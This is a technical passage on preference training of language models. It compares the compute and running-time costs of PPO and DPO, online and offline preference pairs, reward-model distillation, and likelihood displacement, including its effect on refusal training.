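During training, a GPU can process all the tokens of a finished response together. During sampling, each token depends on the ones before it, so the model needs a separate pass for every token. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which describes Nvidia's software for preference training, explains that memory speed limits these passes more than arithmetic speed does. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the GPU reads 16 GB of weights for each new token. An A100 GPU reads about 2,000 GB per second, so a token takes about 8 milliseconds and a 500-token response about 4 seconds.

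During sampling, a GPU can use one read of the weights for every response in a batch, so larger batches are more efficient until memory runs out. But responses differ in length, and GPUs that finish early must wait for the longest response to finish. *OPPO* (2025), which proposes a way to overlap the stages of PPO, puts GPU utilisation during sampling below 40%.

Arithmetic alone is a misleading guide to PPO's running time. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual approximation that a training pass takes 6 operations per parameter for each token. A forward pass takes 2. With four networks of equal size and one training pass per batch, PPO spends 2 operations per parameter for each token on sampling, 6 on running the reward, value and reference models, and 12 on training the policy and value models. Sampling is only a tenth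 of the arithmetic, yet *RLHFSpec* (2025) puts it at more than 68% of the running time. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *OpenRLHF*, measured 80% with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

### Faster sampling

The largest improvement since 2023 has come from inference engines, programs designed only to generate text. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that one such engine, vLLM, generated text from a 7-billion-parameter model 12 times as fast as Hugging Face's standard library.

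Hu and colleagues built vLLM into OpenRLHF, a framework that puts the four networks on separate GPUs. They compared it with DeepSpeed-Chat, which shares every GPU among all four, leaving less memory for large sampling batches. The table shows how many seconds each framework took to run PPO on 1,024 prompts.

| Model size | GPUs | DeepSpeed-Chat, sampling | DeepSpeed-Chat, total | OpenRLHF, sampling | OpenRLHF, total |
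|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 16 | 590 | 855 | 263 | 471 |
| 13B | 32 | 1,147 | 1,529 | 372 | 609 |
| 70B | 32 | 3,473 | 10,407 | 2,253 | 4,489 |

At 7 billion parameters, faster sampling accounts for 85% of the time OpenRLHF saved over DeepSpeed-Chat. Sampling still took 56% of OpenRLHF's time at that size and 50% at 70 billion. Hu and colleagues developed OpenRLHF, but they also tuned DeepSpeed-Chat and fixed some of its bugs before the comparison.

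After each update, the training program must also send the new weights to the inference engines. This transfer took 4 seconds in the 7-billion-parameter run and 112 seconds in the largest run.

Removing the value model also saves time, but RLOO and GRPO lose some of that time generating extra responses. GRPO can't use a response until the whole group is finished. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this wait is a particular problem for systems that sample and train at the same time.

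### Sampling and training at the same time

Ordinary PPO alternates between sampling and training, so GPUs reserved for one job are idle during the other. Noukhovitch and colleagues ran both at once, with one GPU sampling responses from the current policy while the others trained on responses from the previous step, so the training data was slightly out of date.

The main experiments on overlapping generation with training used online DPO, which samples two responses to a prompt, has a reward model pick the better one and applies the DPO loss. For an 8-billion-parameter chatbot, one version alternated between generation and training, while the asynchronous version ran them at the same time. Both generated responses with vLLM on one GPU and trained on seven others, so the comparison isolates the benefit of overlapping. The asynchronous version took 38% less time, and both versions won 57.2%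 of comparisons with human-written responses. On school mathematics problems with a smaller model, the asynchronous version cut training time from 218 to 129 minutes with no loss of accuracy.

Training on older data does more harm. In a test on TL;DR that sampled up to 64 batches at once before updating on them, results with two batches were close to those with one, but quality fell as the number grew. PPO did best on fresh data and lost far more quality than online DPO as the data aged. Larger policies lost less quality when trained on old responses.

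The best split of GPUs between sampling and training depends on which is slower. In a run with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the sampling GPU was idle half the time, so it generated four responses per prompt and the model trained on the best and worst. This made training 2.5 times as fast as alternating between sampling and training, but the policy moved further from the SFT model.

Speed gains can be much larger for big models. With equal numbers of GPUs, *LlamaRL* (2025) made each training step 2.5 times as fast at 8 billion parameters and 10.7 times as fast at 405 billion. Its 8-billion-parameter model matched the alternating version on mathematics tests, but stable training required a correction for out-of-date responses. With a delay of five steps, *OPPO* found slower learning and a worse final model. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a few responses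 can come to dominate REINFORCE and GRPO updates when delays are long. A delay of one step therefore seems to do almost no harm, while longer delays need a correction.

### Measured running times

Few papers time PPO and DPO on the same hardware. *REBEL* (2024), which introduces another reinforcement learning method, did so with 2.8-billion-parameter models on A6000 GPUs, averaging over 100 batches of 512 prompts. DPO and plain REINFORCE needed less time and memory than REBEL. PPO needed more because it trains two networks, and RLOO needed more when it generated four responses per prompt. With two responses per prompt, RLOO needed about as much as REBEL. Dropping the value model therefore doesn't necessarily save time or memory if the replacement method generates much more text.

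More recent comparisons mostly use GRPO. Li timed DPO and a GRPO variant on school mathematics. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) compared DPO with GRPO for extracting information from texts, using adapters for both. The largest figures come from *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), which adds up the compute used in the final training runs for Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The table gives GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour).

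| Comparison | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, 1.5B model | 0.33 | 2.8 | 8 |
| *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* | 32.6 | 160–320 | 5–10 |
| Morrison and colleagues, all Olmo 3 models | 1,947 | 115,142 | 59 |

Response length explains much of the difference between these ratios. Olmo 3 includes reasoning models, whose sampled responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens. All the post-training specific to the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 96,561 GPU-hours, compared with 7,128 for the ordinary assistant of the same size. Even with asynchronous training, the GPUs that updated the reasoning models spent about 75% of their time waiting for responses. This problem would be much smaller for a summariser that writes 50 tokens.

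None of the three comparisons measures PPO with a reward model trained on human preferences. That setup would need extra memory and compute for a value model and a reward model, but its responses would usually be shorter than a reasoning model's. Li's figure for DPO leaves out the time needed to generate the preference pairs. The ratios of 5 to 10 are therefore a better guide for ordinary assistants than the ratio of 59, but still a rough one.

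Differences among the direct methods are small. *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026) reports training times for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on four A100 GPUs: 4 hours 20 minutes for DPO and 3 hours 11 minutes for SimPO, which has no reference model. SimPO took 27% less time, close to the 25% expected from DPO using 6 operations to train the policy for every 2 it uses on the reference model. Storing the reference log-likelihoods always saves memory, but it saves computation only if training passes through the pairs more than once.

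### Costs outside the training run

Paying people to compare responses can easily cost more than the computation. At an assumed five minutes each, the 64,832 TL;DR comparisons would have taken about 5,400 hours to collect. The 8-billion-parameter DPO run above used about 17 GPU-hours, or $52 at the $3 per GPU-hour that Li assumed. PPO needs preference pairs too, so including the cost of collecting them makes the relative cost difference between the methods smaller. Reusing existing pairs avoids this cost. Zhao and colleagues, for example, trained on comparisons collected for other models.

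Sample-and-rank also needs a ranking model, which is not included in the count of p during policy training. Under the 16-byte assumption, training Zhao and colleagues' 11-billion-parameter ranking model takes 176 GB, while training the policy takes only 12 GB. Stiennon and colleagues' PPO setup, with four networks of 6 billion parameters, takes 216 GB. The two projects are therefore much closer in peak memory than in memory for policy training. Judging the sampled summaries takes further computation, but it can run in parallel.

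Failed runs add to the compute a project uses. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that its main reinforcement learning stage used 1,697 GPU-hours, and failed attempts brought the total to 2,472. Continued pretraining, SFT and preference optimisation together took 327. Hardware problems can also delay training. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that stability problems took up at least one day of a five-day reinforcement learning run, and that an unstable cluster stretched DPO runs that should have taken about 18 hours over several days.

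Experiments before the final run often use more compute than the run itself. Morrison and colleagues attribute 97.1% of their GPU-hours for DPO to development, against 91–93% for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning took 59 times as many GPU-hours as DPO for the final run, but roughly 20 times as many when development is included, which brings DPO's total to about 67,000. Researchers tend to run more experiments when each needs less compute, so the relative saving on a single run overstates the saving on a project. High compute requirements can also limit what researchers test. Ivison and colleagues cut their larger datasets to 60,908 pairs for comparing PPO with DPO because they lacked the compute to use them whole.

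None of these papers measures engineers' time. Zhao and colleagues say that PPO requires "niche expertise". A PPO developer has to place four networks on GPUs, keep the inference engine's weights up to date and find out which part is at fault when the reward stops rising. With direct SLiC-HF or DPO, a small team can start from its existing SFT code. Frameworks such as OpenRLHF now handle much of the work for PPO, but developers still have to tune it.

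Reusing a reward model can offset some of the resources needed to train it. For its larger summarisation models, *REBEL* used reward models that other researchers had already trained. The same reward model can score several policies, choose checkpoints or label new pairs for DPO. But a policy that has improved a lot may still need new human comparisons.

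## Choosing which response pairs to train on

DPO and the other direct losses work with any preference pairs, whichever model wrote the responses. The choice of pairs can matter more than the choice of loss, as it did in Liu and colleagues' experiments on HH.

The table lists the options from least to most work.

| Source of the pairs | Extra work | Remaining mismatch with the policy |
|---|---|---|
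| Existing pairs from other models | None | Present from the start, and grows during training |
| Pairs sampled once from the SFT model | Sample and label before training | None at first, but grows during training |
| Pairs resampled every round (iterative training) | Sample and label between rounds | Grows within each round |
| Pairs sampled at every step (online training) | Sample and label before every update | None |

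SLiC-HF's sample-and-rank version uses the second option. Every option after the first needs a judge for new responses. People can label a few rounds, but online training needs far too many labels for them to provide. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, saw a change in behaviour only after about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 samples. A reward model or a general language model therefore usually does the labelling.

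### Iterative and online DPO

Iterative DPO usually works as follows:

1. Train a reward model on the existing human preference pairs.
2. Have the current policy write several responses to each prompt in a batch.
3. Score the responses and pair the best with the worst.
4. Train the policy on these pairs with the DPO loss.
5. Return to step 2 with the updated policy and new prompts.

Online DPO shortens each round to a single update. In the version by Guo and colleagues, a larger language model replaces the reward model and picks the better of two responses. It judges each pair in both orders, and averaging the two judgements cancels any preference for the first or second position. The same procedure works with the IPO and SLiC losses.

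Developers also have to choose a reference model. *BPO* (2024) notes that offline methods fix it to the SFT model, but argues for keeping an online policy close to the model that generated its data. Xu and colleagues did something similar in their iterative experiments, using each round's final policy as the reference model for the next round. The loss then penalizes only the policy's movement since the last round, so the policy can end up far from the SFT model even if β is large.

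### Does this still avoid reinforcement learning?

When a reward model labels the policy's own responses, iterative and online DPO have every part of RLHF except the policy-gradient update. That update accounts for how changing the policy changes which responses it generates, whereas online DPO treats the sampled responses and their labels as fixed data.

In practice, the two kinds of update can be very similar. Suppose RLOO, the reinforcement learning method without a value model, samples two responses to a prompt. Let r⁺ and r⁻ be their rewards, and let h be the preferred response's lead in log-likelihood relative to the reference model. The updates are

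RLOO: ½ · (r⁺ − r⁻ − β · h) · [∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)]

online DPO: β · σ(−β · h) · [∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)]

Only the weights in front of the brackets differ. At the start of training, when h is 0, β = 0.1 and rewards of 2 and 1 give RLOO a weight of 0.5 and online DPO a weight of 0.05. If the rewards are 1.1 and 1 instead, RLOO's weight falls to 0.05, while online DPO's stays the same because its loss depends only on which response won. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) criticises this use of offline losses in online training because they were never properly adapted to it, and proposes training on scores instead of binary preferences.

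*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) classifies training on new responses scored by a learned reward model as "offline model-based RL". The responses are new, but all the human judgements come from a fixed dataset. The term fits PPO and online DPO equally well.

"Without reinforcement learning" therefore accurately describes offline DPO and SLiC-HF's direct version. Applied to online DPO, it means only that training uses no value model or policy gradient. The developer still has to sample responses during training, and the policy can still over-optimise the reward model.

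### Repairing a mismatch on SafeRLHF

Xu and colleagues tested several sources of pairs on SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They merged the labels into one preference by choosing the more helpful response if both were safe and the safer one otherwise. They started with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a separate set of general instructions.

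For some runs, they first fine-tuned this model further on the safe responses in SafeRLHF, producing the "safe SFT model" in the table. Automatic evaluators gave the scores and measured helpfulness relative to Beaver, a model released by SafeRLHF's creators.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harm (lower is better) | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca SFT model | −2.62 | 1.50 | 41.6% |
| DPO from the Alpaca SFT model | −4.19 | −0.97 | 55.4% |
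| DPO from the safe SFT model | −1.62 | −3.50 | 71.8% |
| … after removing pairs of two unsafe responses | 2.46 | −4.88 | 80.8% |
| … after removing pairs of two safe responses | −2.86 | −6.82 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | −3.22 | −5.23 | 86.7% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | −3.27 | −8.83 | 99.7% |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | −3.26 | −10.21 | 99.9% |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | −2.96 | −11.07 | 99.9% |
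| PPO from the Alpaca SFT model | 1.69 | −12.08 | 99.5% |
| PPO from the safe SFT model | 4.47 | −12.33 | 99.6% |

Starting DPO from the safe SFT model raised the share of safe responses from 55.4% to 71.8%. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a smaller mismatch between the model and the preference data. But fine-tuning on safe responses also teaches safety directly, so the smaller mismatch may account for only part of the gain.

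The choice of pairs had a large effect too. Removing pairs of two unsafe responses improved both safety and helpfulness. Removing pairs of two safe responses made the model safer but much less helpful. This is expected under the labelling rule, which rewards helpfulness only in pairs of two safe responses.

Iterative DPO began by sampling responses from the safe SFT model, and a learned reward model labelled them. After four rounds, it matched PPO on safety, with 99.9% safe responses, but its helpfulness score was only −2.96. PPO scored 1.69 when it started from the Alpaca model and 4.47 when it started from the safe SFT model, and the second is the fairer comparison. Iterative DPO was also less helpful than offline DPO that started from the safe SFT model.

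Fresh pairs therefore fixed safety but not helpfulness. Almost every response was safe from the second round on, so the labels should have depended mostly on helpfulness, yet two more rounds raised it by only 0.31. The reward model probably doesn't fully explain this, because PPO also used a learned reward model. On HH, which has no such split between two goals, iterative DPO's reward score was between those of DPO and PPO.

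### The same losses offline and online

Guo and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS, the smallest model in Google's PaLM 2 family, with three direct losses. The offline runs used the human preference pairs in TL;DR and HH, while the online runs used the policy's own responses, labelled by the much larger PaLM 2-L. Human raters then compared the offline and online versions of each model.

| Task and loss | Online better | Tie | Offline better |
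|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| TL;DR, IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| TL;DR, SLiC with a reference model | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% |
| HH helpfulness, DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| HH harmlessness, DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

The choice of loss mattered less in online training. On TL;DR, the three offline models had average quality scores between 2.93 and 3.46 out of 5, while the online models all scored between 3.84 and 3.95. In a four-way comparison on TL;DR, raters preferred online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, conventional RLHF 6%, and reinforcement learning with AI labels 3%, with ties making up the rest. Online DPO wrote longer summaries, but they also scored higher than the other models' summaries of the same length.

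The main weakness of this comparison is that the online and offline runs had different labellers. Guo and colleagues repeated online DPO on TL;DR with smaller labellers, and fresh samples evidently didn't help there without a good one. With Gemini Pro as judge, online DPO beat offline DPO 82.1% of the time when PaLM 2-L supplied the labels, 46.7% with the medium-sized PaLM 2-S, and only 35.8% with PaLM 2-XS, which is the same size as the policy. Human raters scored the PaLM 2-XS version 3.41, close to offline DPO's 3.46.

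Results were better on HH helpfulness, where a PaLM 2-S policy trained online with labels from the smaller PaLM 2-XS beat offline DPO 59.4% of the time. This may be partly because HH's human labels are noisier than TL;DR's, which puts a weak automatic judge at less of a disadvantage.

Developers can also change what a prompted labeller rewards without collecting new human data. When Guo and colleagues asked the labeller to favour "helpful and very short" responses, the average response length on HH fell from about 120 tokens to 40. Quality fell from 4.08 to 3.26, only slightly above the SFT model's 3.19.

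### Which explanations of the gap survive?

A fair comparison of online and offline training has to give both the same preference information. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human raters to relabel four datasets: TL;DR, the two halves of HH, and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. Offline training used the relabelled pairs directly. Online training used them to fit a smaller preference model, which then labelled the policy's own responses. Both used the IPO loss.

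At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, online policies generally did better than offline ones, and the best online results were higher on all four datasets. The team had searched over settings only for the offline runs, which makes the online advantage more convincing. They then tested five explanations for it.

| Explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data cover a wider range of responses | Save all the pairs from an online run, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
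| The offline responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs from the final online policy | Only slightly better than the SFT model |
| Offline policies are worse at ranking responses | Compare ranking accuracy with the quality of the policy's own responses | Little correlation |
| Losses that contrast two responses cause the gap | Fine-tune on the better response only | Gap remains, except on Chatbot Arena |
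| The policies are too small | Train policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | Gap narrows slowly |

The most revealing test is shuffling the saved pairs. Offline training on the pairs in their original order repeats the online run exactly. Shuffling keeps every example, but each pair no longer matches the policy at that point in training, and most of the benefit disappears. When the team fine-tuned on only the better response, though, training on the shuffled data worked about as well as online training, so coverage can't be ruled out as the explanation with that loss function.

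The third test measured separately how well policies rank responses and how well they write them. Offline policies ranked 60–70% of the pairs in the original dataset correctly, and online policies slightly under 50%, yet the online policies wrote better responses. Offline training teaches a policy to distinguish between two fixed responses, which only indirectly affects what it writes. In online training, the responses change as the policy improves, so it never becomes good at classifying a fixed set.

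Of the datasets that Tang and colleagues built for offline training, the best had at least one response from the SFT model in each pair. Pairs of much better responses from later policies helped less. This favours sampling from the SFT model over collecting excellent responses from elsewhere, at least for a single round of offline training. The experiments used T5 models and an automatic judge, so the differences may not be the same size for current assistants.

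### When fresh samples matter

Tajwar and colleagues used tasks with a known reward to study when on-policy data matters. In one, shorter responses earned higher rewards, so the SFT model rarely wrote the best responses. In another, the best length was the dataset's average of 203, which the SFT model often produced. PPO did better with fresher samples on the first task, but freshness made almost no difference on the second.

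A third task also rewarded short responses, but 95% of the responses in its preference data were artificially truncated, so the data looked unlike the SFT model's output. Fresh samples gave an even larger advantage in the reward model's score on this task. DPO on fresh pairs learned faster and did better than offline DPO and reinforcement learning on both tasks that rewarded short responses, but all the methods performed similarly on the task that rewarded average length.

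Developers can partly check whether existing pairs are enough by sampling several responses per prompt from the SFT model. If good responses are common, the existing pairs may be enough. If good responses are rare, a fixed dataset provides little information about how to reach them, and resampling is worthwhile.

The samples don't have to come from the very latest version of the model. Tang and colleagues found that shuffling the online data lightly did no harm, although heavy shuffling did. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that online DPO still worked when the data was slightly out of date. These results support a compromise between iterative and online training, sometimes called semi-online training, in which the model that generates responses gets new weights every few steps.

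Reusing samples has different effects from training on samples generated by an older version of the model. In experiments by Tajwar and colleagues, PPO did about as well with eight updates per batch as with one, probably because clipping limits the effect of outdated responses. For a method that simply fine-tuned on the best samples, two updates per batch worked better than one, but more than two hurt performance.

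### Why sampling helps if it adds no information

The advantage of online training is puzzling because the reward model is trained only on the human preference pairs, so its labels for new responses add no new human judgements. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO lead to the same policy, whatever the amount or coverage of the data, assuming that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards and that training finds the best solution in both cases.

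They then tried to reproduce these conditions on TL;DR with Pythia models. The reward model and the policy started from the same SFT model and learned from the same pairs. For the online version, the starting policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model selected the best and worst, and DPO trained on the resulting pairs. Every comparison used the same DPO settings, so only the data differed. This amounts to one round of iterative DPO, since the policy did not generate new responses at every step.

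Training on the new pairs still beat offline DPO by about 10 to 12 points, as judged by GPT-4o, and the lead stayed roughly constant with fewer human pairs. A round of sampling also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO on the same human data.

Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations:

- Online training might keep the policy closer to the reference model. But both versions used the same regulariser.
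- Extra samples might make optimisation easier. But adding prompts from the SFT dataset, which nearly tripled the training data, barely changed the win rate.
- Reward models might benefit more from varied data. But sampling still improved the offline DPO policy when all the original pairs came from the SFT model.

Their preferred explanation is that judging is easier to learn than generating. Suppose people prefer short summaries that mention the main point. A reward model has to learn to recognise these two features, while a policy has to learn which words to write, one after another, for every post. With limited data, the reward model may learn the rule when the policy can't. Sampling and further training then turn that rule into a policy. Offline DPO must instead search among all possible policies, including many that fit the pairs but don't correspond to any simple rule.

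This resolves the puzzle, because the equivalence proof assumes perfect learning. Sampling can help the policy use information already in the data, even though it adds no information about human preferences.

The first test was whether summaries are easier to judge than to write. A reward model much smaller than the policy was nearly as good at choosing the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one was no better. This fits the explanation, although the test measured only how large a model must be to judge summaries.

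Swamy and colleagues then designed two tasks on which judging should be about as hard as generating. In the first, the policy wrote two-word summaries, which require little planning, and a round of sampling improved the win rate by only about one point. In the second, the reward was word overlap with the human reference summary. A perfect judge would need to know the reference, and could then generate a perfect summary by copying it. Sampling brought no improvement on this task.

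These are good tests because the explanation could have failed them, but other accounts also fit the results. Offline DPO's two-word summaries may already have been close to the best possible. In the overlap task, the reward model could not infer the reference for an unseen post, so its labels were probably poor, and poor labels would make sampling useless whatever the reason for its usual advantage. The theory also predicts that the gap will vanish with unlimited human data, but the gap showed no sign of shrinking within the data available. The explanation is plausible but not established, since all the evidence comes from summarisation with small models.

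### Explicit and implicit rewards

If judging is easier to learn, a separate reward model should rank responses more accurately than DPO's implicit reward. Swamy and colleagues compared three kinds of reward with the same base model and data. A separate reward model was the most accurate on held-out pairs, followed by the policy's summed log-probabilities without a reference model, and then DPO's implicit reward. The order was the same when each reward was used to pick the best of many new summaries from the SFT or DPO policy.

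Tang and colleagues also found that their preference models ranked pairs more accurately than offline policies of the same size. Their comparison is less controlled, because a preference model takes both responses as input together, while an implicit reward scores each one separately.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) repeated the comparison on HH with explicit and implicit models that each scored responses separately. A larger reward model's preferences were treated as the true ones. The explicit model estimated the preference probabilities more accurately and was better at identifying the best and worst of 2 to 16 new responses.

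One likely reason is that DPO's implicit reward model can fit the data in more ways than the explicit model can. The explicit model uses one small layer to turn its internal representation of a response into a single number. The implicit reward is a sum of log ratios, one for each token, and each ratio depends on a layer that covers the whole vocabulary. When Zhang and colleagues randomly flipped the preference labels, the implicit model could memorise them, while the explicit model did no better than chance. The implicit model can therefore also memorise mistakes in real labels.

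### Distilling a reward model into offline training

Zhang and colleagues used this finding to improve offline DPO without sampling any new responses. Their method, DP3O, first trains a reward model on the existing pairs. It then uses the model's estimate p, the probability that people would prefer the response marked as preferred, to soften the label:

t = α + (1 − α) · p

The loss on a pair becomes

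−t · log σ(β · h) − (1 − t) · log σ(−β · h)

With α = 1, the target t is always 1 and this is ordinary DPO. If α = 0.5 and p = 0.7, then t = 0.85. The loss then pushes the responses apart only until σ(β · h) reaches 0.85, at a β · h of about 1.7, and pulls the policy back beyond that point. Ordinary DPO would treat the pair as a certain win and continue to increase β · h.

The controlled comparison used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and 4,700 HH prompts. Iterative DPO divided the same number of prompts among three rounds, with eight responses per prompt. The table shows the average of two win rates, against the starting model and against the dataset's preferred responses. For the last two columns, the researchers flipped some of the preference labels.

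| Method | Training time | Original labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.92 hours | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O | 1.55 hours | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 2.67 hours | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With the original labels, DP3O closed about half of the gap between DPO and iterative DPO, and took 42% less time than iterative DPO. Zhang and colleagues call DP3O's performance comparable to iterative DPO's, although it was almost five points lower. Because DP3O used no new responses, its improvement over DPO supports the idea that part of iterative DPO's advantage comes from its reward model. Replacing the explicit reward model with an implicit one made DP3O worse.

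DP3O's advantage over DPO was smaller on general chat. On AlpacaEval 2, its length-corrected win rate was 17.6% with a Mistral model, compared with 15.1% for DPO, and 19.3% with Llama 3, compared with 18.2%. The researchers took the DPO results from Meng and colleagues' paper instead of training those models themselves, so small differences in setup could explain part of the lead.

Resampling can train a policy on the reward model's mistakes again and again. This happened to iterative DPO in the experiments with flipped labels, where each round started with hard labels from a reward model that had learned from noisy data. With 45% of labels flipped, the final policy was much worse than the model it started from. That noise level is extreme, but 30% is plausible, since HH's crowdworkers often disagreed with Anthropic's researchers. Before running several rounds of sampling, a developer should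 check the reward model's accuracy on carefully labelled pairs, including some from the current policy.

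## How direct losses fail and how to notice

A DPO run can reach a low loss and still make the model worse. The loss depends only on the log-likelihoods of two fixed responses to each prompt, but many of DPO's failures involve other responses. PPO has related problems, but it generates text throughout training that a developer can read. An offline direct run generates no text unless the developer samples from the model.

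### Likelihood displacement

In the earlier DPO example, β was 0.1 and the reference model gave the preferred response a log-likelihood of −42 and the other response −40. Suppose training takes the policy to −47 and −52. The log ratios are then −5 and −12, so the lead h is 7 and the loss is 0.403. This is lower than the 0.474 loss of a policy at −40 and −43, even though the preferred response is about 1/150 as likely as under the reference model.

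In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability during training. Probabilities add up to 1, so other responses must gain what the preferred one loses. Displacement is benign if those responses are just as good, such as paraphrases of the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

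Razin and colleagues reproduced it in about the simplest setting possible. They used DPO to train a model on a single prompt, a statement that the model had to agree or disagree with in one token. The table shows the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs, each on a different prompt.

| Model | Training pair | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
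| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |

Earlier work had attributed displacement to small models, long responses, large datasets or the SFT stage. None of these is necessary, since displacement also occurred with one prompt, one-token answers and no SFT.

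The cause lies in how a model scores tokens. It turns the prompt into a vector and multiplies that by a vector for each token. DPO moves the prompt's vector towards the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred one's. With made-up vectors, let "No" be (−1, 1), "Never" (−2, 1) and "Yes" (1, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 0), and a step in that direction changes the score of "Never" by −2, "No" by −1 and "Yes" by +1. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains the most. (Training also changes the tokens' own vectors, which this example ignores.)

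For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score called CHES. Let H⁺ and H⁻ be the sums of the model's internal vectors over the preferred and dispreferred responses. The score is

H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

and a high score predicts a fall in the preferred response's likelihood. The team trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The higher a group's score, the further its preferred responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups they became more likely. The number of edits that separate the two texts, an obvious alternative measure, predicted almost nothing.

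### How displacement removed refusals

The same team used DPO to train two models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model ranked refusals higher. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on test prompts. Both models already refused most requests, so both responses were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs, and training one refusal against another lowered the probability of refusing at all.

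These responses came from the models themselves, so sampling new pairs doesn't prevent the problem if the two responses are too alike. When the team kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, refusal rates rose. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more brought back the drop in refusal rates. Discarding at least 85% of a dataset is a serious drawback when the model also needs to learn other things from the pairs. A less drastic option is to remove pairs whose responses are of the same type, since these tended to have high scores. That may be why removing pairs of two unsafe responses helped Xu and colleagues on SafeRLHF.

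### Changing the loss

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty when the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. With r⁺ and r⁻ as the implicit rewards of the two responses, the loss is

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻ − λ · max(0, −r⁺))

According to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024), Pal and colleagues set the penalty's weight, λ, between 5 and 500. In the example, where r⁺ is −0.5 and r⁻ is −1.2, setting λ to 5 gives a penalty of 2.5 and raises the loss from 0.403 to 1.95. The policy at −40 and −43 has no penalty, so its loss stays at 0.474 and DPO-Positive ranks the two policies correctly.

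In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) object that the penalty is finite, while the dispreferred response's log-likelihood can fall without limit. The policy at −47 could return to a loss of 0.403 by lowering the dispreferred response's log-likelihood from −52 to −77. DPO-Positive therefore discourages displacement but doesn't rule it out.

Developers can also add an SFT loss on the preferred response, as SLiC-HF does on its target text, but its weight is hard to choose. Cho and colleagues calculate that with β = 0.1 and a weight of 1, the SFT term pushes the preferred response up at least ten times as hard as DPO does, and its share of the total push grows as DPO's gradient shrinks. In their analysis of a single pair, weights of 0.01 and 0.1 did not fix DPO's problem, and a weight of 10 pulled the policy far from the reference model. In the refusal experiments, an SFT term stopped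 the drop, but filtering the pairs raised refusals more.

Cho and colleagues' method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the policy's probability for the dispreferred response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's. Lowering the policy's probability for that response then soon stops reducing the loss. If the mixture is half and half and the loss falls at every step, the preferred response keeps at least half of its probability under the reference model. The proof covers only a dataset with one pair, so it doesn't guarantee this in a real training run. No remedy has become standard, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls displacement a critical issue for direct methods.

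This failure has no exact counterpart in PPO. PPO can also make a good response less likely, but it samples the responses that become more likely, and the reward model scores them. If a policy drifted from refusing to complying, it would start generating compliant answers, and a sound reward model would give them low scores.

### When a falling likelihood is harmless

Displacement is easy to see if the training code logs the log-likelihoods of the preferred and rejected responses separately. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs for 1,000 passes. The gap between the responses grew from 11.7 to 128.6, while the preferred responses' log-probability fell from −247.2 to −308.3. Training for that many passes exaggerates the effect. The fall can also start late. In *ACPO* (2026), which studies models that read images as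 well as text, the preferred responses' implicit reward rose at first and then declined markedly after step 1,000.

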